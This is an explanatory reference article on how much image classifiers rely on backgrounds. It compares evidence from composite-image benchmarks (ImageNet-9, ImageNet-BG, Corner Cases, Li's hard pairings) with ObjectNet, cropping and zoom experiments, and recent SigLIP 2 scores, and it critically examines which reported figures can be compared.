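A search that tries thousands of combinations of objects and backgrounds on the same photographs and keeps the hardest can still exaggerate how hard that combination is, because part of the difficulty will come from chance features of those photographs. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) measured how much of the difficulty remains on new photographs. Li used photographs from COCO, a collection with outlines drawn around its objects, and chose eight kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, and eight kinds of background, such as sea and grass. A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, so there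 are 40,320 possible pairings.

The pairing of objects with backgrounds chosen for the test was the one on which twenty ImageNet classifiers were least accurate. Li then tested twenty other classifiers, counting only those whose number of correct answers hardly changed when the object was pasted back into its own photograph. On the photographs used for the search, the chosen pairing lowered their accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings, but the lower bound on that drop was only 1.3 points after allowing for the search over all 40,320 pairings. On 1,600 new photographs, accuracy dropped by 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2. Most of the pairing's difficulty therefore carried over to classifiers and photographs not used to choose it.

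The drop was also very uneven, with airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea producing about 70% of it on the new photographs. Li also compared each combination with the same objects on plain grey, using the twenty classifiers used to choose the pairing. Buildings lowered their accuracy on airplanes by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by 4. Accuracy on dogs changed by about two points at most on any background. An average over classes can hide that classifiers hardly depend on the background for some classes and fail badly on the wrong background for others.

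### ImageNet-BG: real scenes and plain colours

ImageNet-9 has only nine broad classes, so it cannot show which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depend most on their backgrounds. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) tests the narrower classes. It takes objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-level outlines, and pastes them onto real and abstract backgrounds. ImageNet-9, by contrast, has to estimate the outlines from boxes. The real backgrounds come from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, and from a collection of textures. The abstract ones include plain white, plain black and random noise. The dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones.

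Some objects are hard to recognize once cut out, such as a seat belt without its seat, which looks like a strip of cloth. Piekarek and Szyc therefore had people rate how well each class's objects work when moved to another background, from "bad" to "very good". The ratings were based on the object's size, its detail, how cleanly it was cropped and how distinctive it was. For five of the 13 models, the table gives accuracy over all classes and the drop on real backgrounds with and without the lower-rated classes.

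| Model | Unaltered | Abstract | Real | Drop on real, all classes | Drop on real, "very good" classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet 152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT L | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 4.9 |

ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, lost the least. Piekarek and Szyc report that it declined by 6.4% on real backgrounds, which matches its average drop in percentage points on classes rated "good" or "very good". The drop is 9.5 points over all classes and 4.9 over the "very good" ones alone, so the choice of classes can change the result by a factor of about two. Excluding poor cut-outs is sensible, but it may also exclude classes whose objects are small or hard to recognise on their own, for which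 the background would be most useful to a classifier.

A white or black background contains no misleading scene, so the abstract backgrounds help separate a classifier's need for the original background from the influence of a misleading one. For ResNet 152, they account for 11.1 of the 14.2 points lost, so most of the drop comes from losing the original setting or from the cutting and pasting. Real scenes account for only about three points beyond the loss from abstract backgrounds, compared with 9.4 for MobileNet V3, a small network designed for phones. Piekarek and Szyc also tried three ways of choosing the real backgrounds and found no significant differences between them.

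Results vary far more between classes than between models. Averaged over all the models, accuracy on basketballs fell from 96.4% to 21.9% on real backgrounds and to 23.3% on abstract ones. Since accuracy fell almost as far on abstract backgrounds, misleading scenes can't be the main cause. The models apparently need something that usually accompanies the ball, such as players or a court. Accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% to 10.2%, but the raters called the maypole cut-outs "questionable", so a person might not recognise them either.

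Many of the same classes stand out when the objects are removed instead. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper erased the labelled objects from ImageNet photographs and recorded how often a ConvNeXt network still gave the right label. They listed maypole, basketball, volleyball, canoe and bearskin (a tall fur hat) among the classes with high accuracy without the object. Accuracy on all five also falls by more than 60 points on real backgrounds in ImageNet-BG. The two tests have different flaws, since erasing objects leaves holes to fill and ImageNet-BG uses pasted cut-outs, so their agreement is good evidence that networks identify these classes by their settings.

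Some classes became easier to classify, including cartons, notebooks, wine bottles and hooks. Accuracy on hooks rose from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract backgrounds and to 44.7% on real ones. This is probably because the original photographs show other objects, which the models name instead, and cutting out the hook removes them. Since these gains offset losses on other classes, a model's average drop in accuracy understates how many labels depend on the rest of the picture.

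### Small and off-centre objects

A background can influence the label more when the object is small. *Corner Cases* tests this with a dataset called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The researchers cropped each object along its bounding box and used a neural network to fill the hole it left. They then resized the crop to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it onto an image 224 pixels wide. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own refilled background or one from a random image. This gives twelve combinations of size, position and background, each with 50 test images per class.

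ConvNeXt-Base was the most accurate of the five networks in the main comparison. It scores 85.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (112 pixels) | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 (84 pixels) | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
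| 1/16 (56 pixels) | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For central objects, the random background lowers accuracy by 12 points at the largest size, 24 at the middle size and 39 at the smallest. Shrinking an object makes it harder to recognise on both backgrounds, so that doesn't explain why the difference between them triples. Even the largest of these objects is smaller than the typical ImageNet object, which fills more than a third of the picture. Results on typical photographs therefore understate how much a classifier will rely on the background when objects are distant.

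The evidence on position is weaker. *Corner Cases* concludes that models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy in most cases, but it doesn't consistently widen the difference in accuracy between own and random backgrounds. At the largest object size, the difference is wider in the corner for four of the five networks, and at the smallest it is narrower for all five. The smallest size is hard to interpret because several networks score under 4% on random backgrounds in the corner, so their accuracy can barely fall further. It is safer to conclude, as the paper also does, that size matters much more than position.

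Zhang and colleagues found that the scene helped viewers very little once an object filled about a twentieth of the picture. ConvNeXt-Base, by contrast, does three times as well on the original background as on a random one when objects fill about a sixteenth of the picture. The comparison is loose, because the viewers' test removed the background while the network's replaced it with a misleading one, but the difference is large.

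The rectangular crop includes a margin of the old background, which may help the network on a random scene. When the makers cut along estimated outlines instead, the drop in accuracy from a random background rose from 12 to 25 points for ConvNeXt-Base at the largest size. Overall accuracy also fell, which the makers attribute to poor outlines for small and thin objects such as insects, so the larger drop may partly reflect damaged objects. Objects without bounding boxes cause an error in the opposite direction from the margin. They stay in the picture when the boxed object is erased, so an object's "own" background sometimes contains another example of its class.

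A second version of the test places objects from ten classes on backgrounds with especially strong cues. Networks recognise these ten classes, nine of them dog breeds, mainly by the object itself. The backgrounds come from classes such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, which ConvNeXt-Base often identified with the object erased. With the largest crop in the centre, that network's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the original backgrounds to 45.4% on the new ones. With that crop in the corner, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0%.

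These backgrounds were chosen partly using ConvNeXt-Base, but they were also hard for ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 35.6% with the object in the centre and from 78.6% to 28.6% with the object in the corner. A classifier can therefore misclassify a dog that fills a quarter of the picture if the rest looks enough like a bobsled run.

### Which figures can be compared?

Three of the published drops are almost equal, but they don't measure the same thing.

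| Drop | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 points, ResNet-50 in ImageNet-9 | Composites with a fitting background | Composites with a random background | 9 broad classes |
| 6.4 points, ConvNeXt-L in ImageNet-BG | Unaltered photographs | Composites with a real background | ImageNet classes with good cut-outs |
| 6.6 points, 14 classifiers in the test by Li | Composites with random pairings | Composites with the hardest pairing | 8 broad classes |

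The ImageNet-BG figure includes any accuracy lost to the cutting and pasting itself, which the BG-Gap largely excludes. Its closest match in ImageNet-9 is the full drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, which is 19.9 points for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but the two figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other because the networks, classes and cut-outs all differ. The drop that Li measured comes on top of any harm that random backgrounds already do, so it doesn't measure the total.

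The differences between own and random backgrounds in *Corner Cases* are closer to a BG-Gap, since both conditions use composite images. But "own" means the scene the object was photographed in, whereas Mixed-Same uses a scene from another image of the same class. The original scene probably suits the object better, which would make the difference larger.

Comparisons are safest within one test, between models that saw the same images and chose among the same labels. The ranking of models in ImageNet-BG and the changes with object size in *Corner Cases* both meet that condition. BG-Gaps from Xiao and colleagues meet it only within each group of networks, because the ImageNet-trained networks choose among 1,000 labels and the IN-9L-trained ones among nine. The 35%, 52% and 87.5% are shares of images or foregrounds that meet a particular condition, not differences in accuracy. The 87.5% would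 probably rise if the search had more backgrounds to choose from, even if the classifier stayed the same.

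## What does ObjectNet show about backgrounds?

ObjectNet consists of new photographs of real objects in real rooms, so it avoids the artifacts of edited images. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a far larger drop than ResNet-50's 6.0-point gap in ImageNet-9. Rotation and viewpoint vary along with background, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the drop is due to backgrounds.

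### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that workers could not easily move, safely photograph or agree on, such as beds, fire alarms and armbands, and 52 that too few people own, such as golf clubs. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on those without training it further.

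Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, took the photographs at home with their own phones. Each worker chose an object they owned from a list of ten, or asked for another ten. Barbu and colleagues then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees), which gives 600 possible combinations.

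To explain the rotation, the phone showed an animated box with marked faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The box then stayed on the screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested pose. For nearly all classes, they saw a written description of the object but no picture, since a picture might have led them to choose similar-looking examples.

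The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. Another problem was that 20% came from workers on shared premises, where the same backgrounds would have appeared repeatedly, and 10% showed the object in the wrong room. ObjectNet has no training set, and the licence on its Hugging Face page forbids using the images to tune any model. Each image has a red border one pixel wide so that people can recognise copies in other collections.

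The random assignment is the main strength of the design. Most photographs of kettles on the web probably show kitchens, but an ObjectNet worker was just as likely to be asked to photograph one in a bedroom. The type of room therefore gives a classifier almost no information about the class. Some other cues remain, such as hands, since Barbu and colleagues mention that people are more likely to hold certain objects.

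ObjectNet's control over backgrounds is also fairly coarse. Workers received no instructions about where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the surroundings should be. A kettle "in the bedroom" could be on a bare floor or on a desk full of other things. All four rooms are places where people keep household objects, so ObjectNet contains no pairing as misleading as a truck on the sea.

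### The drop and two results offered in support

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 shared classes. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, whether they counted the top label or the top five. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the accuracy gap stayed about the same. They attribute the drop to ObjectNet's random rooms, rotations and viewpoints.

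To support this, Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their licence and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs.

| Photographs per class used for retraining | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not reported |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

The ObjectNet paper argues that if classifiers did badly only because the cameras or homes were unfamiliar, training on a few ObjectNet images should have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on 8 images per class raised accuracy by 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 37 points on 11 other datasets.

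That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 37 points seem to be measured from networks trained on one example of each class, so most of the gain came from learning new classes. ResNet-152 had already been trained on the shared classes in ImageNet, so it had less to learn. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the network's visual features unchanged, which limits how far it can adapt. And even if ObjectNet is hard because of its random conditions, the result doesn't show whether rooms matter more than rotations.

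The other supporting result is human accuracy, which was about 95% across seven annotators, though Barbu and colleagues call this figure preliminary. The annotators said which objects were in each scene, and could presumably name several, whereas a classifier's top-1 score depends on a single label. The 95% therefore isn't a fair target for the networks, but it means that most of the photographs contain enough information to identify the object. The photographs that people consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a class, or viewpoints that hid the object's shape. Borji also found some wrong labels, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray.

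### The gap between rooms

The most direct evidence on backgrounds is a comparison between the four rooms. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy. Averaged over classes, accuracy was 15 points higher in a class's best room than in its worst. The same procedure gave differences of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

Ranking within each class is reasonable. If toasters are easiest to recognize in kitchens and pillows in bedrooms, a plain average over all classes would hide both effects.

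ResNet-152's 29% is already an average over good and bad rooms, so even at face value, the 15-point gap between the best and worst rooms doesn't measure how much backgrounds contribute to the drop. If accuracies in the four rooms are evenly spread, using only the best room for each class would raise accuracy by half the gap, or 7.5 points, which is about a sixth of the 40 to 45 point drop.

The room comparison could also miss part of the effect, because even the best of the four rooms may be a poor match for the settings in ImageNet. If a network has learned to associate bicycles with streets, it will lose accuracy on bicycles in all four rooms, and comparing the rooms with each other won't reveal the loss they share.

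### How much of the gap could be chance?

Ranking the rooms produces a gap between the highest and lowest even when the rooms make no difference. If four people each toss a coin 41 times, one of them will get the most heads and another the fewest, but that doesn't show that the coins differ. The following calculation, made for this reference and not taken from the paper, estimates the gap that chance would produce in ObjectNet.

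Borji counted 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared classes, an average of 164.4 per class, or about 41 per class and room. For a network that is right 29% of the time, the standard error of the accuracy in one room is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} = 0.071$$

or 7.1 points. When four independent values vary around the same average in a bell-shaped curve, the largest exceeds the smallest by 2.06 standard deviations on average. Chance alone would therefore give a gap of 2.06 × 7.1, or 14.6 points. The published gap is 15.

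This estimate assumes that every class has the same accuracy, which makes it somewhat too high. Barbu and colleagues report accuracies of 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. If the network almost always gets a class wrong, its accuracy on that class can't vary much between rooms by chance. If half the classes had an accuracy of 9% and the other half 49%, the average would still be 29%, but the expected gap would fall to 12.6 points. Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The rooms don't have exactly equal numbers of photographs, and photographs from the same home may share bad lighting that causes the network to get them all wrong.

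So chance could account for most of the 15 points, but rooms may still have an effect. Under the same assumptions about class accuracies, a true difference of about 8 points between the best and worst rooms would produce a measured gap of about 15. It is therefore hard to tell a moderate effect from a very small one using the published statistic.

The result for viewpoint is a little stronger. With three viewpoints, each class has about 55 photographs per viewpoint, and chance alone would give a gap of about 10 points if all classes had the same accuracy. The measured gap was 15 points.

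The 20-point figure for rotation doesn't fit its description as a simple gap between the best and worst rotations. Dividing 164 photographs among 50 rotations leaves about three for each. In nearly every class, the network would by chance miss all the photographs in some rotations and get most or all of them right in another, so the gap would be far larger than 20 points. Barbu and colleagues may have grouped the rotations or left out the extremes, but the paper does not explain this, so we can't work out how much chance contributed.

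The paper also states that performance mostly returns to ImageNet levels on the better-performing conditions alone. This claim has the same weakness. Each class has only about 164 photographs for 600 combinations of room, rotation and viewpoint, so most combinations have one photograph or none. Choosing the combinations with the highest accuracy would come close to choosing the photographs that the network got right. Selecting the best rooms, rotations and viewpoints separately would be less circular, but would still favour conditions that did well by luck.

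### A ranking on separate photographs

A better test would split each class's photographs into two random halves, rank the rooms using one half, and use the other to measure the gap between the rooms ranked best and worst. If rooms didn't matter, the average gap would be about zero. Any remaining gap would be real, but probably too small, because with only 20 or so photographs per room the ranking would often be wrong. Li's test of hard background pairings took the same precaution by using new photographs to check a pairing chosen on old ones.

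Another option is to shuffle the room labels within each class and recalculate the published gap many times. This would show how large a gap arises by chance, without assuming a bell-shaped distribution or anything about class accuracies.

Both tests require a record of the room each photograph shows. Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, rotation and viewpoint for every image. They write that the project's website offers "additional per-image annotations" but don't say which ones. If these include the room, anyone could run the tests on an existing network, and the licence would allow it because no model's parameters would change.

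Even a gap confirmed in this way would not reflect context alone. Washrooms and bedrooms may differ in lighting, for example, and Borji found ObjectNet photographs in which dim light makes the object hard to recognise. Random assignment would justify concluding that the room caused the difference, but not that the network had associated the object with particular surroundings.

### Unusual poses alone can cause large drops

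Rotation could plausibly explain much more of ObjectNet's difficulty. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested the effect of rotation without unfamiliar backgrounds. They rendered 3D models of 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a table lamp, in many orientations. Each object appeared against two photographs of its usual surroundings and against plain grey. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly over 90% of the time when nearly upright.

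They then compared upright and rotated objects using 38 networks. Rotation lowered accuracy by 29.5 points on average, and by 14.5 to 45.5 points depending on the network. Networks trained only on ImageNet did worst in the unusual poses. The largest drop is as big as the whole ObjectNet drop, even though the backgrounds were either suitable or blank.

Subtracting these figures from ObjectNet's would be wrong, however, because the test includes every angle from 11 to 349 degrees and many large objects that people rarely see upside down, whereas a pen or a safety pin has no obvious upright position. Abbas and Deny also tested about 10,000 frames from videos in which people walked around real objects. Accuracy on these frames was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The videos probably contain fewer extreme views than either ObjectNet or the rendered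 images.

Some of their other results suggest that backgrounds don't account for a fixed share of the ObjectNet drop, because background and pose interact. The best networks became more accurate on rotated objects when the natural backgrounds were removed, apparently because an upright scene conflicts with an upside-down object, while weaker networks benefited from the upright scene.

Abbas and Deny also tested objects that were both rotated and shrunk. Most networks' accuracy on these was close to the product of their accuracies under each change alone. If background and rotation combine in a similar way, the number of points lost to the background depends on what else has changed. Suppose a network is right on 75% of ordinary photographs, and stays right on 60% of those when the objects are randomly rotated and on 85% when they are placed in a random room. Changing only the room would lower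 its accuracy by 11 points, from 75% to 64%. If the objects were already rotated, the same change of room would lower its accuracy by 7 points, from 45% to 38%.

### Cropping to the object

Borji tried to measure the effect of the surroundings by removing most of them. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than with the whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose more, from 26.88% to 70.3%.

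Accuracy on the cropped images was only 10 to 15 points higher than the accuracies Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs. Borji's networks scored lower than theirs on whole photographs, possibly because he didn't average predictions over several altered copies of each image. The 20-to-30-point improvement is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because it comes from running the same code on whole and cropped images. Borji estimated that even adding 30 points to the best published result would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

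A gain of this size might suggest that backgrounds cause half of the drop or more. But cropping changes at least three things together.

Cropping to an object's box makes the object larger in the network's input. These networks receive an image of fixed size, typically 224 pixels square, so if the box covers a tenth of a square photograph, cropping gives the object ten times as many pixels. In *Corner Cases*, shrinking a central object from a quarter to a sixteenth of the picture lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by about 20 points even when the object kept its own background, so size alone could produce a gain as large as Borji's.

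Cropping also removes other objects, which a network may classify instead of the labelled one. A network that makes this error may not have used the other object as a clue to the labelled one.

And cropping removes the context. Only this part of the gain concerns reliance on the background in the sense of being misled by it.

Borji's own explanation is mainly that ObjectNet photographs are more cluttered than ImageNet photographs, which more often show a single object. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), an earlier version of the analysis, Borji presented this as an impression he had not yet checked by counting. Barbu and colleagues describe the ObjectNet photographs differently, with objects near the centre, rarely hidden, and often with little clutter around them.

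To separate the three changes, a researcher could cover everything outside the box with grey and keep the object at its original size. This would remove clutter and context without enlarging the object. The researcher could also enlarge the object and composite it back into a photograph of the room, which would keep the clutter and context.

A smaller experiment by Borji comes closer to isolating the background near an object. He trained three copies of ResNet-18 on 700 images from ten COCO classes, using whole photographs, boxes, or objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. He tested each copy on the same kind of image he had trained it on. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole photographs, 78% on boxes and 80.3% on cut-out objects. Going from whole photographs to boxes added 11 points, but removing the background left inside the boxes added only 2.3. That smaller gain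 amounts to about seven of the 300 test images and could easily be chance.

### Zoom and the centre of the picture

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, studied the same question without boxes. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each scale, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 views per photograph. They then counted how often a network labelled at least one of these views correctly.

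A ResNet-50 scored 36.2% on ordinary ObjectNet images and 76.8% when an image counted as correct if the network got any of its 324 views right. But 324 guesses could cover all 113 classes and so get every image right. The result for a selection of 36 views is more informative, because ResNet-50 reached 69.6%, while 36 different guesses would reach only 31.9%. So the network can recognise the object in many photographs it normally gets wrong if the object is framed in the right way.

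However, the network has no way of selecting the view that gives the right answer. Averaging its predictions over the zoomed-in views lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.2% to 34.2%, and raised that of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, only from 30.9% to 33.9%. Borji's much larger gains came from boxes that a person had drawn around the right object. This again suggests that part of the difficulty is finding and choosing the object, as well as recognising it.

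Taesiri and colleagues also compared the nine crop positions. On ObjectNet, best-case accuracy was about 23 points lower at the worst off-centre position than at the centre. The difference was about 1 to 5 points for ImageNet and most of the other datasets. They attribute ObjectNet's strong centre bias to the tall shape of phone photographs. In a tall picture of an object on a table, the top and bottom may show only wall and floor.

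The shape of a photograph also matters in ordinary testing. The usual procedure shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central square of 224 by 224. A phone photograph with sides in the ratio 9:16 becomes 256 by 455 pixels, so the square contains only 43% of it, and the classifier receives no more than half of the original background. Zooming in further on the centre improved the accuracy of all five ImageNet-trained networks. Taesiri and colleagues therefore warn that a model could improve on ObjectNet by learning to focus on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

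They expected zooming to help because it removes distracting objects. To check that ObjectNet has more of these, they ran a detector that recognises 1,203 kinds of object on ObjectNet and ImageNet photographs from the shared classes. It found more objects per picture in ObjectNet, which supports Borji's impression, but the evidence is weak. The p-values at two detector settings were 0.018 and 0.037, and with thousands of photographs even a small difference would usually give much lower ones. For ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a network mislabelled them, the p-values were below 10⁻²³⁴. Clutter may therefore explain less of ObjectNet's difficulty than the size and pose of the objects do, unless the detector missed many of the smaller items.

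Zooming had the opposite effect on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was highest at the standard scale and fell when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out. Averaging over zoomed-in views lowered it from 66.3% to 58.1%. They suggest that CLIP needs some background around an object, but also that it may already focus on the right region without zooming. Zooming in can also cut off parts of the object, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

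### Recent scores

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing, but it has since closed. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) present a family of Google DeepMind models trained on 10 billion web images and their accompanying text. They tested the models as zero-shot classifiers, which label a picture by matching it to class names, without training on labelled examples from the task. These are some of the top-1 accuracies they list.

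| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 68.3% | 55.3% |
| CLIP, large | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| DFN, large | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% |

The largest model scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but label errors in ImageNet lower scores there, so the difference doesn't show that random rooms and poses are easier to classify. On the same ImageNet photographs with a corrected set of labels, called ReaL, the model scores 88.5%, almost the same as its 88.0% on ObjectNet. The two tests also have different classes, and a zero-shot score depends on how many class names the model has to choose from. For the same reason, the rise on ObjectNet from 29% for ResNet-152 to 88.0% is only a rough measure of progress.

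The large SigLIP 2 and DFN models are more comparable. They differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by 8.2 on ObjectNet, so ObjectNet measures something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture. One possible reason for the larger gap is that the network used to filter DFN's training pictures was tuned on ImageNet and two other datasets, and so may have favoured pictures resembling ImageNet's.

Part of that seems to be the ability to use fine detail. Tschannen and colleagues adapted the base-size SigLIP 2 to several image sizes. Going from 224 to 512 pixels raised its accuracy by 4.2 points on ObjectNet and 3.0 on ImageNet. The backgrounds were the same at both sizes, so a model can improve on ObjectNet without relying less on them.

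The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 88.0%, so an unhelpful room can cause an error in at most 12% of the photographs. The share is probably lower, because some photographs have wrong labels or show hidden or blurred objects. The model also cannot have reached this score by guessing from the type of room, because workers photographed every class in all four types. It must recognise most household objects without the help of a typical setting.

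The score is much weaker evidence of how strongly backgrounds influence a model. A room in a house is seldom strongly associated with one wrong class, so a model could do well on ObjectNet and still mislabel a cow on a beach. ObjectNet contains no animals, vehicles larger than a bicycle or outdoor scenes, for which the pasted-image tests found some of the largest effects. A high score also doesn't explain why a model can recognize objects in unusual rooms. The model may rely mainly on the object, or its billions of training pictures may have included enough kettles in bedrooms that the setting is no longer unusual.

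## Do composite images isolate the change of background?

A composite lets a researcher choose what goes behind an object, whereas ObjectNet's design controlled only the type of room. But cutting and pasting also changes the picture in other ways that may affect a classifier. The size of this effect varies considerably. In ImageNet-9, moving an object to another fitting background lowers an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by more than twice as much as then replacing that background with a random one. In a stricter design from November 2026, pasting an object back where it came from changes average accuracy by less than a point.

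### What pasting changes

The first problem is the outline used to cut out the object. An outline that is too wide includes some of the old background, such as a green fringe around a dog pasted onto snow, while one that is too tight cuts off ears, legs or antennae. Even an accurate outline can look too sharp, because a camera slightly blurs the boundary between an object and its background.

The object may also look wrong in its new place. A dog pasted onto snow may be lit from the left while the snow is lit from the right, and the dog casts no shadow. A beetle can end up as large as a tree. ImageNet-9 also introduces tiled patches and, in some versions, large areas of pure black.

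A missing leg makes an object harder to recognise, while a rim of lawn or the outline of a hole can help the classifier identify it. These artifacts can therefore make a classifier's reliance on the background look larger or smaller than it is.

### What a covered object still reveals

Xiao and colleagues trained some networks on Only-FG and Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't help predict the label, so these networks can show how useful background clues are. The table compares them with two networks trained in the usual way.

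| Trained on | Black box | Tiled box | Black silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-FG | 23.6% | 22.6% | 27.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 15.3% | 14.6% | 26.7% |
| Smaller IN-9 training set | 32.9% | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| IN-9L | 34.0% | 43.6% | 55.8% |

Tiling the covered box lowers the Only-FG network's score by only one point, which is odd if the box's size explains that score. Perhaps the network can infer the size from the seams almost as well as from a black rectangle. Alternatively, the rough cut-outs in the training set may have kept strips of the original scene, so that the network learned a little about backgrounds such as lawns and water.

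The Mixed-Rand network scores 11.4 points higher when the object is replaced with a silhouette (an object-shaped hole) than with a black box. Most of that gain probably comes from the shape. For the IN-9L network, the difference is 21.8 points in the paper's table but about 13 in its text. The figure in the text may come from comparing silhouettes with tiled boxes, for which the difference is 12.2 points. Some of the 21.8 points may not come from shape, because a silhouette also leaves visible the part of the scene between the object and the edges of its box.

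The filling also affects the score. The IN-9L network scores 9.6 points lower with black boxes than with tiled ones, although the scene outside the box is the same. An estimate of how much a network learns from backgrounds can therefore change by nearly ten points when only the filling changes.

### Splitting the loss in two

Accuracy drops in two steps, first from ordinary photographs to Mixed-Same, then from Mixed-Same to random backgrounds. These are the losses in percentage points for three ResNet-50s.

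| Trained on | Original to Mixed-Same | Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13.9 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| IN-9L | 6.4 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| Smaller IN-9 training set | 12.2 | 20.2 | 32.4 |

The ImageNet and IN-9L networks lose almost the same amount in total, but in opposite proportions.

All ten networks that Xiao and colleagues compared show the same pattern. The five trained on ImageNet lose more in the first step (11.4 to 21.3 points) than in the second, while the five trained on IN-9L lose less in the first (6.4 to 10.5 points) than in the second. One possible reason is that ImageNet networks have more labels. An odd-looking picture can push them towards a label outside the nine classes. An IN-9L network has no such labels, and the background in Mixed-Same supports the correct label.

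The first step introduces both pasting artifacts and a real change of background, because the nine classes are broad. For example, a penguin cut from an ice field and pasted among the branches behind a robin counts as Mixed-Same, since both are birds. Part of the 13.9-point drop may therefore come from reliance on the background that the BG-Gap doesn't measure. If artifacts lower accuracy as much on same-class backgrounds as on random ones, the full effect of the background on the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is between 6.0 and 19.9 points.

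### When subtraction removes the artifacts

The assumption behind the BG-Gap, that artifacts cost as much on fitting backgrounds as on random ones, may not hold. Let $B$ be the gap that perfect pasting would give, and let $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{rand}}$ be the points that artifacts cost on fitting and random backgrounds. Then

$$\text{BG-Gap} = B + (c_{\text{rand}} - c_{\text{same}})$$

There are reasons to expect artifacts to reduce accuracy by different amounts on same-class and random backgrounds, and the difference could go either way. A green fringe around a dog blends into another dog's lawn but stands out against water. This makes artifacts more harmful on random backgrounds, so the measured gap is too large. But the fringe is also a clue to the right class, and it helps more when the rest of the background suggests a wrong one, which makes the gap too small.

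Artifacts could also make a classifier misclassify a fixed share of the images it would otherwise get right. Suppose its accuracies on the two kinds of background would be 95% and 87% without artifacts, and artifacts turn one in eight correct answers into errors on each kind. The accuracies would fall to about 83% and 76%, so the gap would shrink from 8 points to 7.

In the published results, the IN-9L network scores 89.9% when objects are placed on fitting backgrounds, 84.1% on black (Only-FG) and 75.6% on random backgrounds. The objects are cut out in the same way in all three versions, so any damage to them is much the same and can't easily explain the differences. Mismatches between an object and its new surroundings could still explain them, as could the network's unfamiliarity with black backgrounds.

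### A design that reuses the same cut-outs

Karl Li built the test of hard pairings so that most artifacts cancel. It uses COCO's outlines instead of GrabCut. The eight kinds of object are car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train. The eight kinds of background are sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds. Each background is a square cut from a photograph in which one kind of material covers at least 90% of the pixels and no labelled object appears, so there is no hole to fill and no tiling.

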